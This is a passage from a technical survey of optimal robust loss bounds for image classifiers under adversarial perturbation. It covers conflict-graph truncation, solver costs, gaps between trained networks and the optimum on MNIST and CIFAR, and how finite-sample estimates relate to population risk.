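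To find out which costs allow an efficient algorithm, Altschuler and Boix-Adserà reduce the transport problem to a simpler search. Each point is given a value, and the task is to find the group whose cost minus the sum of its members' values is lowest. They prove that an efficient algorithm for either problem gives one for the other. The search is NP-hard for several families of costs, including sums of pairwise costs and costs that favour groups of dissimilar points. It is tractable for others, such as barycentre problems in a low, fixed number of dimensions. For an attacker with a fixed budget, the corresponding task is to find a conflict whose q values add up to more than 1.

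García Trillos and colleagues cite the general result that the problem is hard for some costs, but this does not imply that it is hard for the cost in the attacker's problem. Neither they nor Dai and colleagues prove that computing L* is NP-hard.

For ℓ∞ attacks, computing the lowest robust loss exactly is NP-hard if the number of classes may grow with the dataset. The proof is a short reduction that turns any graph with N vertices into a dataset with one example per vertex. Each example has its own label, a weight of 1/N and N coordinates, one for each vertex. In the coordinate for vertex v, v's own example is at 0, the examples of its neighbours are at 1.5 and all others are at 3. With an attack budget of 1, two examples conflict exactly when an edge joins their vertices. The region the attacker can reach from each example is a box, and boxes that all overlap in pairs share a common point.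 The sets of conflicting examples are therefore the graph's cliques, the sets of vertices that are all joined to each other. The attacker's program then finds the minimum fractional cover of the graph by cliques, a known NP-hard problem. This argument does not cover ℓ2 attacks or rule out a fast method for exactly ten classes.

### Operation counts for the two solvers

García Trillos and colleagues compare a general linear-programming solver with their version of the Sinkhorn algorithm. For ten classes of 100 examples, they give these worst-case orders of growth, leaving out constants and logarithms:

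| | No truncation | Conflicts of at most 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 100³⁰ | 100⁹ |
| Sinkhorn | 100¹⁰ | 100³ |

The linear-programming figures are the cube of the number of conflicts, while Sinkhorn's cost is nearly proportional to that number. For a fixed budget, they prove that Sinkhorn comes within δ of the truncated optimum after on the order of

m²K²M ln(κKn) / δ²

operations. Here M is the number of conflicts on the list and κ is the size of the largest class divided by n. The result assumes that the classes have similar sizes and that no example has a very small weight. Doubling the list doubles the work, whereas halving the permitted error quadruples it.

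The constants are so large that for ten classes of 100 examples, with m = 2 and δ = 0.05, the proven limit is about a billion updates, each of which adjusts one class. This worst-case figure is a poor guide to actual running time. In García Trillos and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Sinkhorn still finished at budgets where they had to stop the linear-programming solver. Its bounds were slightly lower, as expected from its entropy term. On six synthetic classes of 100 points, with triples included, even η = 0.1 gave a result close to the exact truncated value.

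### Measured running times

Dai and colleagues timed their bounds on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 4, using ten 2.4 GHz processors and, for most runs, the commercial solver Mosek:

| Bound | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| L*(2), pairs | 188 |
| L*(3), up to triples | 10,414 |
| L*(4), up to quadruples | unfinished after 86,400 |
| L_co, classes paired in advance | 328 |
| L_CW, upper bound | 192 |

Adding triples made the computation take 55 times as long, nearly three hours instead of three minutes, but did not noticeably raise the bound, even though there were about 100 times as many larger conflicts as pairs. The upper bound L_CW takes its weights from the solution for L*(2), so computing it added only about four seconds to the time for pairs.

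Dai and colleagues call L_co the most efficient bound to compute, but here it took 1.7 times as long as L*(2). The reported time is for solving all 45 two-class problems one after another, about 7 seconds each, with the algorithm from Bhagoji and colleagues' 2021 paper. The problems are independent, so a computer could solve them in parallel. L_co is more useful at larger budgets, where Dai and colleagues could still compute it but the truncated programs were too slow. However, wherever they had both bounds, L_co was much lower than L*(2) and therefore much less accurate.

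Penka's measurements show that either the search for conflicts or the solver can limit the computation. For 1,000 synthetic points in ten classes, an exhaustive search at the largest budget found nearly 10 million conflicts. The open-source solver HiGHS had difficulty with programs of that size, so Penka switched to Mosek. For 3,000 test images from 30 classes of CIFAR-100, the search was the bottleneck. At an ℓ2 budget of 5.4, it took about 45 minutes and found conflicts involving up to 11 images.

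Genetic search, which looks only for conflicts close to those already in use, came within 1% of the exact value at every budget where Penka could compute both. On the synthetic data, it ran for at most 300 seconds per budget. At larger budgets on CIFAR-100, Penka stopped the search before it converged and had no exact value for comparison, so its bound could be well below L*.

Penka's 2024 method is the newest of these specialised solvers. García Trillos and García Trillos used the general-purpose package CVXOPT for their October 2025 experiments on cross-entropy, and they left distributed algorithms for future work.

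### Why millions of triples can change nothing

At an ℓ2 budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, the 3 million triples and 10 million quadruples had no effect on Dai and colleagues' lower bound. The solution of the program for pairs explains why. This program always has an optimal solution in which every q is 0, 1/2 or 1. If three examples all conflict with each other and one has q = 1, the inequalities for pairs force the other two to 0. If one has q = 0, the other two add up to at most 1. Their total can therefore exceed 1 only if each has q = 1/2.

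Dai and colleagues' histograms fit this account. At small budgets, the distribution of q on MNIST was almost identical with and without triples. At larger budgets, many examples had a q near 1/2 when the program included only pairs. Adding triples shifted some of these values, but the loss hardly changed because few of these examples belonged to triangles whose three members also conflicted jointly.

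The same solution limits how much truncation can lose. Let f be the total weight of the examples with q = 1/2, and lower each of these values to 1/K. The new q satisfies the inequality for every conflict, however large. If a conflict has a member with q = 1, all the others have q = 0. Otherwise it has at most K members with at most 1/K each. Some soft classifier therefore achieves this q, and its loss is f(1/2 − 1/K) above L*(2). The examples with q = 1/2 contribute f/2 to L*(2), so f is at most 2L*(2), and

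L*(2) ≤ L* ≤ 2(1 − 1/K) L*(2).

For ten classes, L* is at most 1.8 times L*(2), the bound from pairs. If L*(2) is 0.01, L* is between 0.01 and 0.018, and finding this range requires no search for triples. Knowing f can narrow the range further. If only 1% of the weight has q = 1/2, the truncation error is at most 0.004.

A low loss guarantees that L*(2) has a small absolute error, but not a small relative one. Suppose 100 equally weighted examples include a cat, a dog and a fox that all share a point, and the other 97 have no conflicts. Then L*(2) is 0.015 and L* is 0.02. The gap is 0.005, but the ratio of L* to L*(2) is 4/3, the largest possible with three classes.

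### Where truncation was accurate

For three-class problems, L*(3) is the exact optimum, so comparing it with L*(2) gives the true truncation error. Dai and colleagues compared them on MNIST (digits 1, 4 and 7) and CIFAR-10 (planes, birds and ships), with 1,000 images per class. The two values differed only once the loss exceeded about 0.4. A second set of three less similar classes from each dataset showed the same pattern, although the loss rose more slowly with the budget.

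García Trillos and colleagues solved the exact program for four classes of 50 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In almost all of their tests, the value from pairs matched the exact one up to a risk of about 0.3. Above that, the truncated value began to fall below the exact one, especially under ℓ∞, as expected for boxes. With ten classes of 100 images, the bounds from pairs and triples were nearly identical below 0.3. This is weaker evidence, because they could not compute the exact ten-class value, which larger conflicts might have raised above both bounds.

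For the full ten-class training sets, Dai and colleagues compared the lower bounds L*(2), L*(3) and L*(4) with an upper bound, L_CW. At small budgets L_CW nearly equaled the lower bounds, so the conflicts omitted from those bounds could add very little to the loss. L_CW rose sharply from a budget of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, leaving a wide range of possible values for L*.

Part of this rise comes from the rounding procedure. If an example and its 100 conflicting neighbours all have q = 1/2, the example has only a 1 in 101 chance of entering the conflict-free set. The soft classifier that lowers 1/2 to 1/K still gives the example's true label a probability of 1/10. At large budgets, L*(2) + f(1/2 − 1/K) can therefore be a much tighter upper bound than L_CW, and it takes no longer to compute.

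The bounds begin to differ at budgets consistent with the distances between images. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from an image to the nearest one of another class ranges from 8.2 for deer to 10.9 for trucks. Since the attacker can move both images, a typical deer image first conflicts with another at a budget of about 4.1, half the average distance. On MNIST the averages are smaller, from 4.3 for the digit 1 to 7.1 for the digit 0. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 1.0, the distance between the two closest images with different labels is enough to show that L* is 0, so there is no program to solve.

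### Many classes and large budgets

Because L*(2) cannot exceed 1/2, truncation at pairs must fail for ten classes at large enough budgets. García Trillos and colleagues consider such budgets of little practical interest, since a risk of 20% is already very high and suggests training with a smaller budget. This is a reasonable argument for choosing a training budget, but it does not help someone who wants to know L* for an attacker with a large budget.

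The evidence on datasets with many classes is mixed. Penka states that truncation would considerably underestimate L* on the 30 CIFAR-100 classes, where conflicts involve up to 11 images. But Dai and colleagues found that larger conflicts made no difference to their bounds on the CIFAR-100 training set, at the budgets they could compute. A truncation error requires large conflicts, but it can be absent even when they occur. Solving the program for pairs on Penka's 3,000 images and comparing the result with the exact value would show whether truncating to pairs considerably underestimates L* on those images.

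## How far trained networks fall short of the optimum

Several studies compare L* with the robust loss of a trained network on the same training images. The network has seen these images, so a gap means that it failed to fit them under attack. The gap does not measure how the network would do on new images. Attacks can only understate a network's robust loss, so the true gap is at least as large as the measured one.

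### Pairs of classes

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues made this comparison for classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (where they are cats and horses), with 2,000 training images per class and an ℓ2 attacker. They trained a small three-layer network for 12 passes through the data on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, for 200 passes on CIFAR-10. They used adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps towards higher loss and returns to the neighbourhood if a step leaves it. Without an attacker, the networks labelled 99.9% of the images correctly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 97% on CIFAR-10.

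Under attack, the networks' loss was higher than the lowest achievable loss, L*, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Training failed to converge at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues believe that at these budgets the attacker can move a large fraction of the images close to the decision boundary.

That is plausible for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where some images of different classes conflict at such budgets. It is less convincing for CIFAR-10. Using 5,000 images per class, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) found that the lowest achievable cross-entropy for cats and horses stayed at 0 up to a budget of about 4.0. The closest cat and horse are therefore about 8 apart, and an attacker who can move each image by 1.5 can close only 3 of that distance. The images may have been close to the boundary this network learned, but the data did not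 require a boundary there.

Under ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training was effective up to a budget of 0.4 on MNIST and 0.3 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, no defence at the time had achieved robust classification at budgets above 0.1, although L* for the two classes is still 0 at 0.1.

### Cross-entropy on the same pairs

The 2021 experiments used a ResNet-18 for all three datasets and measured its loss with AutoAttack. They also included TRADES, a training method that rewards a network for labelling unaltered images correctly and for giving similar outputs on altered ones. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, ordinary adversarial training came close to the lowest achievable cross-entropy. TRADES did worse, although earlier work at smaller budgets had found it more robust. On both datasets, the gap in error rate was much larger than the gap in cross-entropy.

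On two CIFAR-10 classes, by contrast, both training methods reached the optimal cross-entropy of 0 on the training images at a budget of 1.0. On test images, however, the cross-entropy was about 1, higher than the 0.693 of a classifier that always gives both labels probability 1/2. Robust accuracy on the test images was just above 50% at this budget and below 50% at a budget of 2.0.

### Three and ten classes

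Dai and colleagues compared trained networks with the exact optimum on the same three-class problems they used to test truncation. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 20 epochs and a WRN-28-10, a wide 28-layer network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They trained both networks with TRADES and measured the loss under ℓ2 attacks using APGD-CE, the part of AutoAttack that searches for high cross-entropy.

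On CIFAR-10, TRADES could not reduce the loss much below 0.6 at a budget where L* is near 0. With three equally common classes, a classifier that gives every image the same label has a loss of 2/3 at any budget, so training improved on this classifier by less than 0.07. The true loss may be higher because, as Robey and colleagues argued, an attack that maximises cross-entropy can miss errors when there are more than two classes. Standard adversarial training with PGD did worse than TRADES on MNIST and could not fit the CIFAR-10 images at any budget tested.

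Dai and colleagues conclude that current methods have more trouble fitting the training data when there are more classes. Their gap is larger than in the two-class studies, but those studies also used different classes, numbers of images and networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a third class.

For all ten classes, Dai and colleagues used the full training sets. They could not compute the exact optimum, so they compared the trained networks' losses with the range between the truncated lower bounds and the upper bound L_CW. Even at small budgets, the networks' losses were far above L_CW. Some hard classifier has a loss of at most L_CW, so neither truncation nor the advantage of soft classifiers can explain the gap.

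### Certified networks

Dai and colleagues also looked up the best certified networks on a public leaderboard. The table shows their losses as of 2023, next to the loss of a classifier that always gives the most common label:

| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | Best certified loss | Loss of a constant label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
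| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Dai and colleagues give L* as 0 in all four cases, but for MNIST at a budget of 2.0 it is slightly above 0. They calculate an L* of 0.0045 for the digits 1, 4 and 7 at that budget. These digits make up about 31% of the training set, so L* for all ten digits is at least 0.0014. This correction is tiny compared with a certified loss of 0.44.

These gaps may be overestimates, because a certified loss can exceed the true loss and because leaderboards score networks on test images, whereas L* here comes from training images.

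### Larger networks, other activations and fewer hard examples

A network might fall short because it is too small. Dai and colleagues trained three wide residual networks of different sizes on the three CIFAR-10 classes. At a budget of 1, the smallest they tried, the larger networks had a lower training loss. This advantage generally disappeared at higher budgets, where training tended to end at the loss of random guessing.

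Bhagoji and colleagues had already found that a larger network does not guarantee a lower loss. On Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 5.0, the measured training cross-entropy was 0.451 for a ResNet-18, 0.387 for a ResNet-50 and 0.422 for a ResNet-101. The ResNet-50 figure is the impossibly low value mentioned earlier, so the ranking of the three networks is uncertain.

They also tried more than 15 activation functions, the non-linear functions applied between a network's layers. None gave a significantly lower loss than the usual ReLU, which replaces negative values with 0, and several gave a much higher one. On MNIST at a budget of 3.0, the training cross-entropy was 0.106 with ReLU, 0.103 with a leaky variant, 0.704 with SELU, 1.056 with ELU and 13.0 with the hyperbolic tangent. The last three networks did worse on their own training images than a constant probability of 1/2, which gives a loss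 of 0.693.

Another possibility is that a few impossible examples make the network learn the rest less well. Dai and colleagues tested this by removing every example with an optimal q below 1, which even the best classifier cannot always get right. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 3, the loss over the whole training set, including the removed examples, was 0.64 after training without them and 0.57 after training with them.

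Removal is unlikely to help much when L* is small, because few examples then have a q below 1. If the q values come from the solution of the pairs-only program described earlier, the share of examples with q below 1 is at most twice L*(2).

The surrogate loss and hard training labels, both discussed earlier, also seem to contribute to the shortfall. But networks do not reach the lowest achievable cross-entropy either, and soft labels closed only part of that gap. Dai and colleagues leave open whether the main obstacle is what networks can represent or how well training can optimise them.

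### A network that does reach the training optimum

When L* = 0, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the nearest training image, achieves zero robust loss on the training images. Suppose the attacker moves a training image x to x̃, at a distance of at most ε. Every training image with a different label is more than 2ε from x, since otherwise the two would conflict, so it is more than ε from x̃. Since x is within ε of x̃, the nearest training image to x̃ has the same label as x.

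A network can represent this rule exactly under ℓ2. The squared distance from x̃ to a training image xᵢ is

‖x̃ − xᵢ‖² = ‖x̃‖² − 2(xᵢ·x̃ − ½‖xᵢ‖²).

The first term is the same for every training image, so the image nearest to x̃ has the largest value of xᵢ·x̃ − ½‖xᵢ‖², which is a linear function of x̃. One linear layer with a unit for each training image computes all these values. A second layer takes the largest value within each class as that class's score, and the network outputs the label with the highest score.

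For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, the first layer needs about 154 million weights, roughly four times as many as a whole WRN-28-10, but current hardware can easily run it. The rule also certifies each training image within a radius of half the distance to the nearest image of another class. Given the average distances that Dai and colleagues report, this radius averages between 4.1 and 5.5, depending on the class. By comparison, the certified networks on the leaderboard already had a loss of 0.6 at a budget of 1.0.

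Nobody would deploy this network, because distances between raw pixel values are a poor guide to what a new photograph shows. But it rules out some explanations of the gap on training images, since a robust network exists at budgets where L* = 0 and can be built without optimisation. It is still unclear why the usual architectures and training methods, which can also classify new images, do not get closer to the optimum on training images.

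Once some images conflict, the nearest-neighbour rule needs a cleaned training set. Dai and colleagues credit Yang and colleagues with independently introducing a conflict graph for this purpose. Yang and colleagues' defence prunes the training set before building a nearest-neighbour classifier. If none of the remaining examples conflict, the rule labels them all correctly under attack, by the argument above.

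### Robust classifiers that are hard to learn

A robust classifier for the whole data distribution can be much harder to find than one for a list of images. Bhagoji and colleagues cite a result by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, who constructed classification tasks for which no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model learns a robust classifier. An algorithm in this model can obtain only approximate averages over the data, such as the average gradient of a loss, and not individual examples. Many standard training methods can work with only such averages.

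The result shows that for some tasks, no practical learner can reach an information-theoretic bound like L*, even with plenty of data. It does not show that classifying photographs of cats and horses is one of those tasks. It also cannot explain a failure on a finite training set with L* = 0, where a learner can achieve zero loss by storing the images. It is more relevant to results on test images, such as those of the two-class CIFAR-10 network that had a training loss of 0 but barely beat guessing on new images.

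### What the early layers discard

L* is defined over all possible classifiers, but a network's later layers can use only the information its earlier layers pass on. Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, adapt the conflict graph to account for this restriction. They fix the first part of a network, a feature extractor f, and study the lowest robust loss that any classifier can achieve when its only input is f(x̃).

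Two examples u and v now conflict if the attacker can give them the same features, even if the altered inputs themselves differ. The smallest budget that creates a conflict is

ε_f(u, v) = min over ũ, ṽ with f(ũ) = f(ṽ) of max(d(u, ũ), d(v, ṽ)).

If f discards nothing, this is half the distance between u and v, as before. Suppose instead that f keeps only the first of two coordinates, with u = (0, 0) and v = (0.6, 4). The full inputs conflict at an ℓ2 budget of about 2.02, but the features conflict at 0.3, because the attacker can ignore the second coordinate. For any linear layer, the required ℓ2 budget is half the length of the part of v − u that the layer does not discard.

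ReLU discards information in another way. If a unit receives −1 from one example and −3 from another, it outputs 0 for both, and the attacker need not do anything to remove that difference. Finding the cheapest collision after such layers is a non-convex problem, so Bhagoji and colleagues search for one step by step:

1. Move both examples to their midpoint, which certainly gives them the same features.
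2. Note which ReLU units are active there. As long as this pattern stays the same, the layers are linear, and a convex program finds the cheapest collision.
3. If the solution lies where a unit is about to switch on or off, and switching it could lower the budget, change the pattern and solve again.
4. Stop when no such change helps.

The search may stop at a local minimum and miss a collision that needs a smaller perturbation. But every collision it finds is real, so the conflict graph contains only true conflicts and still gives a valid lower bound. PGD, the usual attack on networks, was ineffective at finding collisions.

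The optimum can only rise from one layer to the next:

L* ≤ optimum after layer 1 ≤ optimum after layer 2 ≤ … ≤ L(h).

If the lowest achievable robust loss is already high after an early layer, retraining the later layers cannot make the network robust. This matters for transfer learning, where developers reuse the early layers of one network and train only the last few for a new task.

In tests on pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues found that networks could become significantly less robust when linear layers reduced the number of dimensions or when ReLU units discarded information. At certain layers, TRADES produced somewhat less robust features than standard adversarial training. Some of the gap to L* therefore arises before the final layers. The nearest-neighbour network avoids losing information at its first layer, which has far more units than an image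 has pixel values.

### The best scores on current leaderboards

The comparisons above date from 2019 to 2023. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed all 186 robust networks on RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. The most accurate networks under attack were:

| Dataset and budget | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
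| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

All four use MeanSparse, a 2024 method by Amini and colleagues that modifies a network's features after training. The newest entry on the leaderboard is from 2024, so stronger networks from 2025 or 2026 may be missing.

The first row is a large improvement on ordinary adversarial training, which reached about 46% at the same budget in Robey and colleagues' experiments, though under a different attack. The 98 networks in that category average 53.44%.

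For CIFAR-10, L* is 0 at both budgets in the table. The ℓ2 result follows from Dai and colleagues' value of 0 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0. The ℓ∞ result also follows from that value, because an attacker who changes each of the 3,072 pixel values by at most 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of at most √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, which is within the budget of 2.0.

The remaining gap is at least 24.7 percentage points under ℓ∞ and 12.7 under ℓ2, if the training-set optimum is a fair standard for the test images that RobustBench uses to score networks. Mistakes on unaltered images account for 6.4 and 4.5 of these points, and the attack adds the other 18.3 and 8.2. Robust loss never falls as the budget grows, so the ℓ2 network's robust loss would be at least as high at the budgets of 1.0 and 2.0 used in the older comparisons. Certificates guarantee much less robustness, and the 2025 network by Lai and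 colleagues had them for only 40.4% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.42.

Neither Bhagoji and colleagues nor Dai and colleagues computed L* for ImageNet, so the 37.9% loss under attack on that dataset cannot be compared with the optimum in the same way.

Bunzel was mainly interested in how much less accurate robust networks are than standard ones on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the gap averages 7.6 percentage points between networks with the same or a similar architecture. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that describes this trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent. The trade-off does exist for some distributions, including the Gaussian classes discussed earlier. It is not necessary on the CIFAR-10 training images at these budgets, because a classifier with a robust loss of 0 also labels every unaltered image correctly.

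## From a finite dataset to a deployed classifier

Most of the optima so far are for fixed sets of images, but a deployed classifier receives new inputs. Let L*ₙ be the lowest achievable robust loss on a dataset of n examples, and let L* now be the same quantity for the whole population they come from. If the examples are drawn independently at random, L*ₙ underestimates L* on average. A high L*ₙ can therefore show that new inputs are hard to classify robustly, but a low L*ₙ is not enough to show that they are easy.

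### Why a dataset gives too low a value

If a classifier h is chosen before the data are drawn, its expected loss on the dataset equals its population loss L(h). The minimum loss on that dataset, L*ₙ, is at most h's loss there, so E[L*ₙ] ≤ L(h). This holds for every h, so E[L*ₙ] ≤ L*, where L* is the minimum of L(h) over all h.

Adding data never lowers the expected optimal loss. Deleting each of n + 1 examples in turn gives n + 1 datasets of size n. A classifier's loss on the full dataset is the average of its losses on these smaller ones. Each smaller dataset can have its own optimal classifier, so L*ₙ₊₁ is at least the average of the smaller datasets' optimal losses. Taking expectations gives E[L*ₙ₊₁] ≥ E[L*ₙ].

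Suppose a population contains one cat image with weight 0.9 and one dog image with weight 0.1, and the two conflict. Then L* = 0.1. A sample of one example has an optimum of 0. A sample of two contains both animals with probability 0.18, in which case its optimum is 1/2, so the expected optimum is 0.09. For a sample of four, the expected optimum is 0.098. The optimum for an individual sample can be far above L*, even though the average stays below it.

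Dai and colleagues computed the exact optimum for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 on three sets of images:

| ℓ2 budget | First 1,000 training images per digit | Full training set | Test set (about 1,000 per digit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.0020 | 0.0045 | 0.0025 |
| 2.5 | 0.0193 | 0.0260 | 0.0149 |
| 3.0 | 0.0877 | 0.1098 | 0.0773 |
| 3.5 | 0.2283 | 0.2587 | 0.2181 |

The full training set has about six times as many images as the subset, and its optimum is higher at every budget. It is 13% higher at a budget of 3.5 and more than twice as high at 2.0. Conflicts at small budgets require unusually close pairs of images, and a small sample contains few such pairs. The value of 0.0020 corresponds to 6 errors in 3,000 images.

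### How fast the value settles

Replacing one example changes any classifier's average loss by at most 1/n, so it changes L*ₙ by at most 1/n too. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits the random variation of such quantities, then gives

P(L*ₙ ≥ E[L*ₙ] + t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

This formula does not depend on the number of pixels. The full training set has about 18,850 images of the three digits, so with 95% confidence its optimum exceeds the expected value by less than 0.009. At a budget of 3.0, the expected value is therefore at least 0.10, and L* cannot be lower. If the images are independent draws, no classifier can have a robust loss below about 10% on new images from the same source.

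In the other direction, L* could be much higher than L*ₙ. *The Perturbed Variation* (Harel and Mannor, 2012) measures the difference between two distributions by the smallest share of pairs that must lie more than a given distance apart when the distributions are completely paired. For two equally common classes and a distance of 2ε, this share is the transport cost C = 1 − 2L*, so the paper's results also apply to L*.

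In one example, two classes are both distributed uniformly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1. No classifier can tell them apart even without an attacker, so L* = 1/2. But random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always far from each other, so a sample contains very few conflicts. In 100 dimensions with an attack budget of 0.25, L*ₙ is provably below 0.25 with probability at least 99% for any sample size from 37 to about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ per class.

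Harel and Mannor also use McDiarmid's inequality to show that only the bias can shrink this slowly, because the random variation does not depend on the dimension. Estimates from two samples of the same size can therefore agree closely while both are far too low. The similar values from the MNIST subset and test set are not evidence that either estimate has converged.

Harel and Mannor's general convergence theorem, stated for ℓ∞, requires the number of examples to grow in proportion to the number of boxes needed to cover the data. Covering every possible 784-pixel image with boxes of side 0.5 would take 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. Real images occupy a small part of that space, and they expect faster convergence when the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. They also suggest correcting the bias by bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the dataset.

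The theorem must exclude budgets at which L* jumps. Suppose class A lies along a line segment and class B along a parallel segment exactly 2ε away, under an ℓ2 attack. The attacker can merge each point with the one directly opposite, so L* = 1/2. In a finite random sample, no two points are exactly opposite, so L*ₙ = 0 however large n is. Tilting both segments by 45 degrees produces the same failure under ℓ∞. At any slightly larger budget, L*ₙ approaches 1/2 as n grows.

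### What a value of 0 means

For a distance-based attack on inputs that can vary continuously, L*ₙ = 0 means that no two examples with different labels are within 2ε of each other. The budgets used in common benchmarks compare as follows with the average ℓ2 distance from an image to the nearest one of another class, which Dai and colleagues measured for each class:

| Dataset and budget | Largest ℓ2 distance at which two images can conflict | Average distance, by class |
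|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 1.0 | 8.22 to 10.91 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 1.0 | 2.0 | 8.22 to 10.91 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 3.48 | 8.22 to 10.91 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.52 | 3.04 | 4.33 to 7.07 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.33 to 7.07 |

Only the smallest distance can rule out conflicts on CIFAR-10, even though the averages make them look unlikely. In the last row, every digit's average is above 4.0, yet L*ₙ for the digits 1, 4 and 7 is above 0 because some pairs are much closer than average.

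A value of 0 is also easy to obtain. Without an attacker, L*ₙ = 0 for any dataset unless it contains identical inputs with different labels, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. The same is true under attack when the points are far apart, as random points on the sphere are. If such points had coin-toss labels, the nearest-neighbour network described earlier would have zero robust loss on them but would be right only half the time on new inputs, with or without an attacker. Zero robust loss on a training set requires correct answers only within ε of the training examples.

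*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) makes a similar point about trained predictors, whose loss under attack on the training set can be misleading if they have overfitted it. The paper adds a second quantity, based on the training points that touch the border of the prediction band, to measure how closely the predictor has adjusted to its data. The training loss under attack and this second quantity together give upper and lower bounds on the risk for new inputs, whatever the distribution. The gap between the bounds shrinks at a rate of √(ln N/N) for N training points.

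Memorising can also do harm. If a classifier fits a mislabelled training example exactly, an attacker can exploit the error on any new input within reach of that example. A classifier that achieves L*ₙ = 0 on a dataset with wrong labels fits every one of them. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that fitting noisy labels exactly leads to a high adversarial risk once the sample is large enough. Guaranteeing a risk of at least 1/4 takes on the order of ρ⁻ᵈ/η examples in d dimensions, where ρ is the attacker's reach and η the share of wrong labels. This number is enormous for images, but a smaller risk can arise with far fewer examples, especially if the data are concentrated in a small region.

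If the classes are separated in the population and not just in the sample, so that every possible cat is more than 2ε from every possible dog, a classifier that picks the nearer class has no robust loss on new inputs either. A single sampled cat and dog within 2ε of each other would disprove this separation, but no sample can confirm it, because the smallest distance between the classes can only fall as data are added.

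Some methods do not need separated classes. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) describes the adversarial pruning of Yang and colleagues (2020) as a finite-sample approximation to an optimally robust classifier. It also cites Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's proof that nearest-neighbour and kernel classifiers can be robustly consistent when combined with pruning, meaning that their robust loss approaches the optimum as the dataset grows.

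### How much data a robust classifier needs

Consistency alone does not say how many examples are enough. Zhang and colleagues determined the best possible rate for two labels and an ℓ2 attacker, under assumptions about how smoothly the label probabilities vary and how often they are close to 1/2. They measure how far a learned classifier's robust loss exceeds the lowest ordinary loss, and take the worst case over all distributions that satisfy the assumptions. In a simple case, the label probability changes at most in proportion to distance, and the share of inputs for which it is within t of 1/2 is at most proportional to t. The excess is then of order

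n^(−2/(d+2)) + ε.

More data reduces only the first term. Halving it takes 64 times as many examples in 10 dimensions and about 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many in 100 dimensions. The second term would remain even if we knew the distribution exactly, because it reflects the worst-case difference between L* and the lowest loss without an attacker.

*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that, for two classes with suitably regular densities, the optimal robust decision boundary lies within a constant times ε of the ordinary optimal boundary if the ordinary boundary is smooth, or within a constant times √ε if it has corners. The same holds with high probability for the optimal classifier on a dataset of at least about ε^(−Cd) examples, where C is between 3/2 and 3. With ε = 0.1, d = 10 and C = 2, that is 10²⁰ examples.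 Fewer may be enough, since Morris, Murray and Stinson attribute part of this requirement to their method of proof. The theorem does not compare L*ₙ with L*, so an accurate boundary does not imply that the two losses are close.

### Bounds that assume something about the distribution

We can also draw conclusions about new inputs by assuming a property of the population. Dohmatob derived lower bounds on L* for two equally common classes, assuming either that extreme inputs are very rare or that the classes have finite covariances. These bounds use the same definition of error as L* and apply to every classifier, but a finite set of images cannot confirm the assumptions.

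Other work starts from the mistakes a classifier makes without an attacker. In many high-dimensional distributions, almost all inputs lie within a short distance of any region of modest probability. For a standard Gaussian distribution, if a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, at least 50% of inputs lie within 2.33 of an error and at least 99% lie within 4.65. These distances are comparatively small in 3,072 dimensions, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, because a typical Gaussian point is then about 55 from the centre.

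Mahloujifar and colleagues and Dohmatob took this approach in papers from 2019, and Bhagoji and colleagues compare it with their own. Its bounds are informative only above a critical budget. They are also uninformative for a classifier that makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, whereas L* can still be positive, as it is for MNIST at large budgets. Dai and colleagues add that the two 2019 papers use a loss that depends on the classifier's answers to the unaltered inputs, so their bounds cannot be compared with L*.

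A classifier that always answers "cat" looks perfectly robust if we count only the answers an attacker can change, but its robust loss is 1/2 if half the images show dogs. Zhang and colleagues relate these two measures for classifiers with two labels. Let E₀ be a classifier's ordinary loss minus the lowest possible ordinary loss, and let B be the share of inputs on which an attacker can change its answer, whether or not that answer was right. Its robust loss then exceeds the lowest possible ordinary loss by between (E₀ + B)/2 and E₀ + B. If E₀ = 0.02 and B = 0.10, the excess is between 0.06 and 0.12.

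### Certificates for a particular network

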